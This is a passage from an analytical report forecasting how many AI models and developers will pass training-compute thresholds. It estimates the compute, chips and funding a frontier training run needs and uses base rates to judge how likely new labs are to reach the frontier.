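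The simple formula agrees with the median scenario near the frontier. Total training compute in that scenario is about five times the largest run, so the largest run's share is 0.20 and the formula gives 11.5 models within a factor of ten of it, against Epoch's 11. At thresholds further below the frontier, the formula gives too few models. If the largest run starts at Grok-3 in 2025 and grows 4.6 times a year, as Epoch assumes, the formula gives 23 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 115 by the start of 2030, against Epoch's figures of about 30 and 235. The gap arises because the formula assumes an even spread of compute, which puts the same number of models into each factor of ten, whereas most real models are far smaller than the largest. The formula works best for thresholds within about a factor of ten or twenty of the frontier.

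Epoch AI's median forecast is also higher than Kumar and Manning's. It puts 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, while Kumar and Manning don't expect 81 until the end of that year.

The most important input depends on how far the threshold is from the frontier. When Epoch AI varied one input at a time, the number of models near the largest training run had a very large effect on the early counts above 10^26 FLOP but little effect by 2030. By then the frontier is far beyond 10^26, and the count depends more on how many models developers release in total and how their sizes are distributed. Using the size distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 changes the count by up to a factor of two.

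Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. With data up to 2022, its predictions for the number of new models in 2024 were off by 5 on average, across the four highest thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. This is fairly good, since the whole chatbot boom came after the data ended. But for this test Epoch extended the trend in training compute instead of deriving compute from investment, so the test gives no evidence about which investment scenario is right.

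### The counts so far

The most recent published list that names the models is Epoch AI's from June 2025. It identifies 33 publicly disclosed models of at least 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. It also names 22 models that Epoch AI believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced roughly two models above the threshold every month in 2024. That is about 24 a year, close to the 20 a year that the formula gives at a share of 0.20.

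If developers kept releasing two such models a month from June 2025, the total would reach 117 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval. Their median of 165 requires just over three a month. A faster pace is plausible, since 10^25 FLOP becomes cheaper to reach every year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

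There is less data above 10^26 FLOP. Only two models on the June 2025 list have estimates that high, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and the Claude estimate is speculative. Grok 4 followed in July. To match Epoch AI's median forecast of ten such models by the start of 2026, developers would have had to release seven more in under six months. That is possible but would have been a sharp acceleration.

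The median forecast can also be checked against the history of the lower threshold. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP took 27 months to grow from one to 33. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3 in February 2025, so the same pace would give about 33 by May 2027, a few months later than Epoch's median forecast of 30 by the start of that year. An earlier timing forecast did reasonably well. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP during 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year, and Grok-3 came less than two months after the year ended.

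The European Commission may have a better count at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026 it can also demand information and impose fines, so its records should be more complete than any that outsiders can assemble, at least for models offered in Europe.

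### What the public data miss

Epoch AI's projections cover only notable models, which include almost all models near the frontier but leave out many smaller ones. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, about three orders of magnitude below the frontier. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. By 2030, 10^26 FLOP will be about as far below the frontier in the median scenario. If the ratio of 324 to 84 still holds then, around 900 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, including the 235 notable ones in the projection.

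The definition of a notable model has also changed since the forecast. A model used to qualify with 1,000 citations or a training cost of a million dollars. Epoch AI now requires 5,000 citations, or a training cost of at least a million dollars and at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. If cost is roughly proportional to compute, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will no longer qualify on cost once the largest run passes 10^28. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, that would happen around the middle of 2027. Epoch AI's count of notable models could then level off just as the true number rises fastest, and anyone who uses that count to score the 2025 forecasts will need to correct for the change in definition.

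The database also undercounts models from recent years because many are added late. Epoch AI aims to add prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months, and a model that qualifies through citations may take years. Its 2025 data showed the number of notable models with compute estimates falling slightly since 2021. A copy of the database from a year earlier showed the decline starting before 2021, which suggests that much of the apparent decline disappears as more models are added.

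Some of the decline may still be real. Stanford HAI, which uses the same database, reports that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch's median scenario assumes 18% annual growth, and even the conservative one assumes that the yearly total rises by three or four models each year, so a lasting decline would fall outside all three scenarios.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI had training compute figures for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. When it infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the true figure for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

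Errors of this size matter because so many models are close to the threshold. Of the 33 models on the June 2025 list, 25 have a numerical estimate, and 12 of those estimates are at most 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Estimates for the largest training runs are even less certain. Epoch AI warns that an estimate it labels speculative can be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, so the figure for Grok 4 could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

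A developer may also train a large model without ever announcing it. Rahman and colleagues say they do not know how many such models exist. Kumar and Manning's forecast also excludes them because it covers only compute for released models.

Finally, the count depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Developers often take a finished model and train it further, for example to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's projections count DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. The European Commission's guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then makes four reasoning versions of it, using another 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train each one. These would be one model under Epoch's approach and five under the Commission's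 guidelines.

Epoch AI does not always follow the rule in its own lists. Its list of 33 models includes GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. In its full database, Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as the original training plus any fine-tuning, so even a fine-tune that used little compute belongs above the threshold if its base model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting rows therefore counts some models more than once, and these duplicates are hard to remove because the database names a base model for only 19% of entries.

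### From models to developers

Regulators deal with companies, so they also need an estimate of how many developers will make the 165 forecast models. One starting point is the June 2025 list, whose 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Inflection have two each, and Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco have one each.

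That is 2.75 models per developer, and dividing 165 by 2.75 gives 60 developers. Sixty is probably too high. A developer that has passed the threshold usually releases more models above it, so the number of models grows faster than the number of developers. On the list, three companies account for 19 of the 33 models.

A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the number of developers equals the number of models raised to a power below one. A power of 0.71 fits the list, since 33^0.71 is about 12. It also roughly fits the end of 2023, when the rule gives 2.7 developers and three had announced the first four listed models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra). The table applies both methods to the forecast by Kumar and Manning.

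| End of 2028 | Models | Developers, at 2.75 models each | Developers, power rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 (103–306) | 60 (37–111) | 38 (27–58) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 (45–148) | 29 (16–54) | 23 (15–35) |

The power rule is the better guess, but it is based on one small dataset, and the ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the number of models. The starting figure of 12 developers is also uncertain, because for five of them (Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Nvidia), every model on the list is within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold. The table also counts every developer that has ever passed the threshold, even if it has since dropped out, as Inflection has.

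Near the frontier, the number of developers is easier to establish than the number of models. Six models on the list are estimated to have used at least a tenth as much compute as Grok-3, and they come from five developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Another eight models have no numerical estimate, so the number of models near the frontier could be anywhere from 6 to 14. But all eight are from OpenAI or Google, so the number of developers is still five however many of them are near the frontier.

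These figures imply between 1.2 and 2.8 models per developer. If 15 models a year use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, as Kumar and Manning expect, about 5 to 13 developers would produce them. The lower half of that range is more likely, because the leading companies now release several large models a year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run's compute would therefore probably cover fewer than ten developers in 2028, while a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover several times as many.

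Neither number measures who has the most capable models. Moonshot and Alibaba were both in the top five on Epoch's capability index by August 2026, but they were not among the twelve developers with models above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025.

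## Testing which organisations can obtain the compute and money

The estimates so far give the number of developers but don't identify them. To identify them, a forecaster can estimate the compute needed for the next frontier training run, convert it into chips, power and dollars, and check which organisations already have that much or have contracted for it. This test can rule out organisations that could not start such a run in time, but it will not show which of the rest will succeed.

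### The bill for one training run

A training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, since each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time at 40% of its peak speed. That is 694 million chip-hours, which cost about $1.4 billion at $2 an hour.

Two dollars an hour is now too low a price for an H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October an index of completed rentals was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. On-demand chips cost more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, and IntuitionLabs'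 *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) gives prices of around $12 at the most expensive large clouds.

The table shows the cost at $2 and at $2.74. The power figure of about 1,450 watts per H100, which includes the server and supporting equipment, comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Power | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
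|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | $14 million | $19 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 42 MW | $140 million | $190 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 420 MW | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.45 million | 2.1 GW | $6.9 billion | $9.5 billion |

The last row is a guess at the largest run at the end of 2026. It starts from the speculative estimate for Grok 4 in July 2025 and assumes fivefold annual growth over the next 17 months. It could easily be several times too high or too low, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

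The chip counts could also be too high by a factor of about two. The calculation above uses the H100's 16-bit peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second, but the chip works nearly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the 8-bit peak, 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second. A developer that trained entirely in 8 bits, still at 40% of peak, would need about 146,000 chips for 10^27 FLOP.

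### The rest of the budget

A company that can pay for the final training run may still be unable to pay for the experiments that come before it, its staff, and the compute to run the finished model for customers. Experiments can use more compute than the final runs, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users.

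Compute is only part of a developer's budget. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that compute made up 57% to 70% of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute.

These shares give a rough way to estimate a developer's annual spending from the cost of a large training run. Suppose a developer does one large run a year, which uses a quarter of its research compute. If research uses half of all compute, and compute is 70% of spending, the run accounts for 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 9%, of the budget. A developer that does a $1.9 billion run would then spend about $22 billion a year. The quarter is an assumption, and doubling it would halve this estimate.

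A start-up with no customers doesn't pay to serve them, so under the same assumptions it could spend 17.5% of its budget on the training run. Several neolabs have each raised more than $1.1 billion, which would be enough for such a start-up to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. That run would reach a legal threshold set at 10^26 FLOP but would use only a fiftieth of the compute of a 5 × 10^27 FLOP run.

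### What the leading labs have

Epoch AI estimates the total compute that five leading labs use for research, training and serving. The last two columns of the table show what share of each lab's chips a 100-day run would have occupied, based on the 16-bit chip counts above.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Share for 10^27 FLOP | Share for 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
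| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 17% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 18% | 91% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 24% | 122% |
| Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 29% | 145% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 47% | 235% |

The evidence behind these figures varies. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Google's and Meta's ranges are wide because outsiders do not know how each company divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as advertising.

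The forecaster needs later figures for a run that starts in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which implies about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would then occupy about 21% of OpenAI's chips and 30% of Anthropic's. OpenAI's budget suggests a similar limit, since an eighth of the roughly $50 billion it committed to compute in 2026 would buy 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP at $2.74 a chip-hour.

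Google also passes, since it owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Meta probably does too, because it owned about 2.3 million and has signed large cloud contracts since. SpaceXAI may not pass, because although it planned to expand its Colossus 2 site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number this run needs, it is renting part of that site to Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon own enough chips to pass if they take them back from customers, but Epoch AI does not know how many of them they already use for their own models.

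### What Anthropic has signed

Contracts show where compute will go next. Anthropic's are unusually visible because it had to file a prospectus as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Its compute spending was $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates the growth at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026 discloses $895.4 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The largest are listed below. Their terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), except for the Google figure, which comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) and is newer. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs.

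| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
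| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a breach or late delivery |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly |

A forecaster should give more weight to the minimum Anthropic must pay than to a maximum it may never reach. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports that about 80% of the $518 billion in an earlier draft of the prospectus was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Even a firm contract does not guarantee that the supplier will finish the data centre on time.

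The total is nearly seven times Anthropic's $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. But only about $70 billion falls due within 12 months, and a developer can get the chips without having the full price in hand. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a build-out that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, and $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. The combined cost of systems and data centres is roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, at the top of the $35–45 billion range given for 2026 in the LessWrong essay on AI companies.

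Suppliers made this borrowing easier by promising to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt, most of it at 5.75% interest. Lenders provided another $4.5 billion without that guarantee, but they charged 8.5% and will be repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That conclusion applies much better to a company that Google and Broadcom want as a customer than to an unknown start-up. Suppliers therefore help determine which organisations can obtain frontier compute by choosing whom to back, and one of them, Google, also develops rival models.

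### Even insiders misjudge the money

Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to forecast its revenue equally far ahead. It reached its end-of-2026 target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). In November 2025 the company reportedly expected up to $70 billion of revenue in 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026 its quarterly revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised.

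Outsiders who extrapolated the trend also underestimated growth. In early 2026, Epoch AI called tenfold annual growth for Anthropic an aggressive forecast. At that rate, Anthropic would have grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $34 billion by the end of July. The reported figure was $65 billion, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

The errors go in both directions. Axios also relays reports that OpenAI missed its internal revenue and user targets, and that its chief financial officer privately questioned whether it could pay for future compute contracts if revenue did not grow faster. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has described the range of outcomes one to two years ahead as "really, really wide", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). Compounding explains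 much of that range. After 18 months, a company growing 10% a month is 5.6 times bigger, and one growing 15% a month is 12.4 times bigger. A company that orders chips for the faster rate but grows at the slower one has to pay for more than twice the capacity it can use.

A shortlist should therefore treat solvency as a probability. If a developer has contracted enough chips but has a 15% chance of being unable to pay for them, its chance of passing the test is at most 85%.

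### Lead times, and the rental market as a way round them

A gigawatt data centre campus takes one to two years to build, so construction is an early signal of who will have compute. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, for example, covered chips that lenders will still be paying for in summer 2027. Some analysts also argue that these lead times shut out most rivals. A newcomer with a better training method and plenty of money would still wait a year or more for a campus, and in that time the established labs could copy the method and run it on more chips.

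Developers can avoid the wait by renting existing chips. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 100 days. When customer demand exceeded the capacity it had booked, Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, at significantly higher prices than in its long-term contracts. At $2.74 a chip-hour, $5 billion would pay for a run of 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

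Renting makes it harder to infer who trains in a data centre from who built it. An observer who identified Colossus 1 from satellite images would have credited its chips to the wrong developer. The developer using them may change again, since either side can end the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice after the initial periods expire in January and March 2027.

Newcomers have had a harder time getting compute. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which cover the largest clusters, and they renew old contracts instead of releasing the chips. The shortage comes more from existing contracts than from a lack of chips. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s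 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about seven times what a 10^27 FLOP training run needs. A newcomer therefore needs a supplier willing to give it priority, and the forecaster can look for signs that it has one.

### Chip supply in China

The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips such as the H100 to China since 2022, but some are still smuggled in. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's example cluster costs about the same and could train a model with 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The smuggled chips would support a smaller training run, because smugglers may charge a premium and the chips are probably spread among many buyers.

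Companies in China also offer H100s openly for rent. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that in October 2026 a provider in east China quoted 84,000 yuan a month each for 128 units. The hourly rate of 14.58 yuan, roughly $2, implies eight chips per unit, or 1,024 in total. Running at 40% of peak performance, these chips would take about nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP. No customer had completed the deal at the time, so this is evidence only of an asking price.

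Money limits Chinese developers as well. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. On the summer's revenue figures, that is roughly $10 billion a year for all six, less than half the budget that the multiplier above implies for a single company doing a 10^27 FLOP run. Large groups such as Alibaba can also spend profits from their other businesses. Chinese developers can use domestic chips, licensed imports and data centres abroad, none of which these calculations include. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore looks feasible for several of them, but 5 × 10^27 FLOP looks out of reach for now, though a change in US licensing could quickly make that forecast wrong.

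### Cheaper training

Efficient training is a bigger problem for the shortlist than smuggling or renting is, because a developer such as Moonshot can build a highly capable model without passing the compute test. At the prices above, Epoch AI's compute estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies that the final training run cost only about $11 million.

Defenders of the compute filter reply that the largest labs can adopt any efficient method and gain more from it than smaller labs can. The history of reasoning models partly supports them. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and other leading developers soon trained their own models to reason at length. But DeepSeek, which had far less compute than the American leaders, was among the first to catch up, with R1 in January 2025. Copying also helps developers with small budgets, especially when they can train on a stronger model's outputs.

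Someone forecasting the largest training runs can keep the minimum at 10^27 FLOP or higher. For forecasting the most capable models, 10^25 FLOP is a safer minimum, though even that would have excluded Kimi K2.5 on Epoch's estimate. With the multiplier, a run of 10^25 FLOP implies a budget of about $220 million a year for the whole company. Few serious candidates lack that much money, so the forecaster needs other evidence to judge which will succeed.

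## Estimating the chance that a new organisation reaches the frontier

Many young companies can pay for a 10^25 FLOP training run, but most of them will never build one of the world's best models. To estimate one company's chance of reaching the frontier, a forecaster can start with how many earlier newcomers tried, how the successful ones did it and how long they took, and then adjust for the company's own record.

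### Routes into the leading group

In the table, a competitive model is one that put its developer in the ECI's top five or at the top of a ranking of open-weight models.

| Route | Case | Started | Money | First competitive model | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with investors | Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | About $8 billion | None after 30 months | No known release |
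| Researchers with investors | Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Over $2 billion | None after 22 months | Well behind the leaders |
| Researchers with investors | Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | None after 4 months | No launch date |
| Founder with capital | xAI | March 2023 | About $12 billion by end of 2024 | Grok-3, 23 months | Part of SpaceX |
| Own chips and researchers | DeepSeek | July 2023 | Its parent hedge fund's | DeepSeek-V3, 17 months | Just outside the leading group |
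| Established company | Xiaomi | First model April 2025 | Company profits | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, within 18 months | Overtaken by Moonshot |
| State-backed | South Korea's programme | August 2025 | Public chips and data | None after 16 months | Outside the leading group |
| State-backed | UAE's Technology Innovation Institute | 2020 | Public funds | Falcon 40B, about 3 years | Outside the leading group |

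Well-known researchers can raise money long before they have anything to sell. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 and five months later raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation without a product, according to Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025). The company's first general-purpose model, Inkling, took another year. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the model is not the strongest available, open or closed.

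Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three Google colleagues to automate machine-learning research. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. Dean says each of its 43 people is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) points out that the company gave no data to support this.

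SSI is the hardest of the three to judge. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* found that SSI had about 50 employees and had published no model, product or paper. It estimates a 42% chance that SSI will release nothing through 2028. But Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture* reports that Nvidia invested in July 2026 after seeing some of SSI's closely guarded research, and that Nvidia said the deal would increase SSI's compute tenfold.

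xAI and DeepSeek got in faster, and both had chips early. Elon Musk's xAI turned a Memphis factory into a data centre with 100,000 H100s in about four months in 2024. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted exports in 2022. DeepSeek needed no outside investors at first, but The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* reports that it is now close to raising $12 billion.

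A watchlist limited to AI start-ups would miss established technology companies, which can enter with even less warning because they have no funding round to announce. Xiaomi, best known for phones, published its first small MiMo model in April 2025. By October 2026 its MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to FutureSearch.

State-backed projects have the weakest record of the five. Falcon 40B, from an Abu Dhabi government research centre, topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models in mid-2023, but its successors did not keep up. South Korea's science ministry picked five teams in August 2025 to build national models and dropped two the following January. Governments also fund start-ups in the frontier race. The British government's Sovereign AI fund owns part of Ineffable Intelligence, the London lab of former DeepMind researcher David Silver.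 The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) reports that Reflection, an American neolab, is part of a US-brokered deal to build AI in South Korea.

### How many neolabs have made it

Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. If the total includes all $8 billion of SSI's funding and Thinking Machines' $2 billion, the other 27 raised an average of about $480 million each, which is too little to pay for a 10^26 FLOP training run along with experiments and staff.

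None of the 29 is known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. The usual rule is that pretraining, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data, takes 6 FLOP per parameter in use per token. Inkling's pretraining therefore took 6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13), or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), Reflection's first model, Beam, uses 23 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

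For Beam, that leaves out a large part of the training. After pretraining, Reflection spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. It used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Marshall (2026), *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. A GB300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at 40% of peak speed this stage would have used about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

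The true figure is probably lower. Thanh Niên's *Xuất hiện mô hình AI 500 tỉ tham số* reports that the pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 of the same chips, which implies that they ran at about 9% of peak. At that rate, the reinforcement learning used about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That puts Beam's total between 9 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the European threshold but is far below 10^26. SSI could have paid for a larger run, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

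No neolab has reached the leading group either. FutureSearch found in the autumn that models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index, and the ECI's top five developers in August included no neolab.

Zero out of 29 does not mean that the chance is zero. The rule of succession, which Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, handles this case. It begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the record. After s successes in n attempts, the best estimate for the next attempt is

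(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With s = 0, the probability that the true rate is above x is (1 − x)^(n+1), which gives the intervals below.

| Group | Reached the frontier | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist's neolabs | 0 of 29 | 3.2% | 0.2–9.5% |
| The same, if SSI has secretly passed 10^26 FLOP | 1 of 29 | 6.5% | 1.2–15% |
| Six of the best-funded neolabs | 0 of 6 | 12.5% | 0.7–35% |

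The six in the last row are the companies in FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*: SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection, Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs, which was founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. Their estimate is higher mainly because six failures are much weaker evidence than 29. Some of the 29 may not belong in the calculation, since many neolabs are not trying to build a general-purpose model, and excluding them would raise the estimate. A longer list of failures would lower it. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 neolabs with $40 billion in funding over three years, and 0 of 40 would give 2.4%. Radical, which co-led Discovery Loop's funding round, treats these sums as proof that ambition at the frontier is no longer reserved for the largest companies. The funding does show ambition, but it is not yet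 evidence of results.

These companies have also had little time to reach the frontier. If the 29 started at even intervals over two years, they had existed for one year on average, so 3.2% is roughly a company's chance of reaching it in a single year. Averaging over the annual rates consistent with the record gives a chance of k/(30 + k) within the next k years, or 6% for two years and 14% for five.

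Start-ups founded in 2023 did far better. Five of them (Mistral, 01.AI, DeepSeek, xAI and Moonshot) have since appeared in the ECI's top five. Nobody has a reliable count of how many similar companies started that year. If there were 30, the rule gives 6/32, or 19%, and if there were 60, it gives 10%. Mistral and 01.AI took under a year to enter the top five and Moonshot took about three years, so several of today's neolabs could still match that record. But Mistral and 01.AI entered when the field was much less crowded, and both had dropped out a year later.

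### Start-ups that sell up

A newcomer can also stop competing independently before anyone learns whether it would have succeeded. Inflection raised about $1.5 billion and was among the first developers to pass 10^25 FLOP. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of its staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. In June, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, which was building AI agents, and in August Google rehired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI.

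In each case the buyer also paid to license the technology, and the start-up continued as a smaller company. All three would therefore have counted as survivors in a forecast based only on whether a company still exists. Their people kept working on frontier AI. Suleyman now runs Microsoft AI, which makes Microsoft's own models, and Character.AI's Noam Shazeer became a technical leader of Google's Gemini. When a start-up is absorbed, a forecaster should lower the start-up's chance of reaching the frontier and consider raising the buyer's.

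Today's neolabs also face pressure from larger companies that want to buy them or hire their founders. Meta tried to buy SSI in June 2025 and, after SSI refused, hired its co-founder Daniel Gross. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that Thinking Machines lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI three months later, and that large technology companies have offered AI experts more than $300 million. A lab whose main asset is a few well-known researchers can lose much of its value within a week if they leave.

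### Models built on someone else's weights

Some organisations appear to reach the frontier without training a frontier model themselves. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, promoted Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance model, with about 700 billion parameters. When it published the weights, users found DeepSeek-V3's architecture listed in the configuration file. Rakuten had started from DeepSeek's model and trained it further, largely to improve its Japanese.

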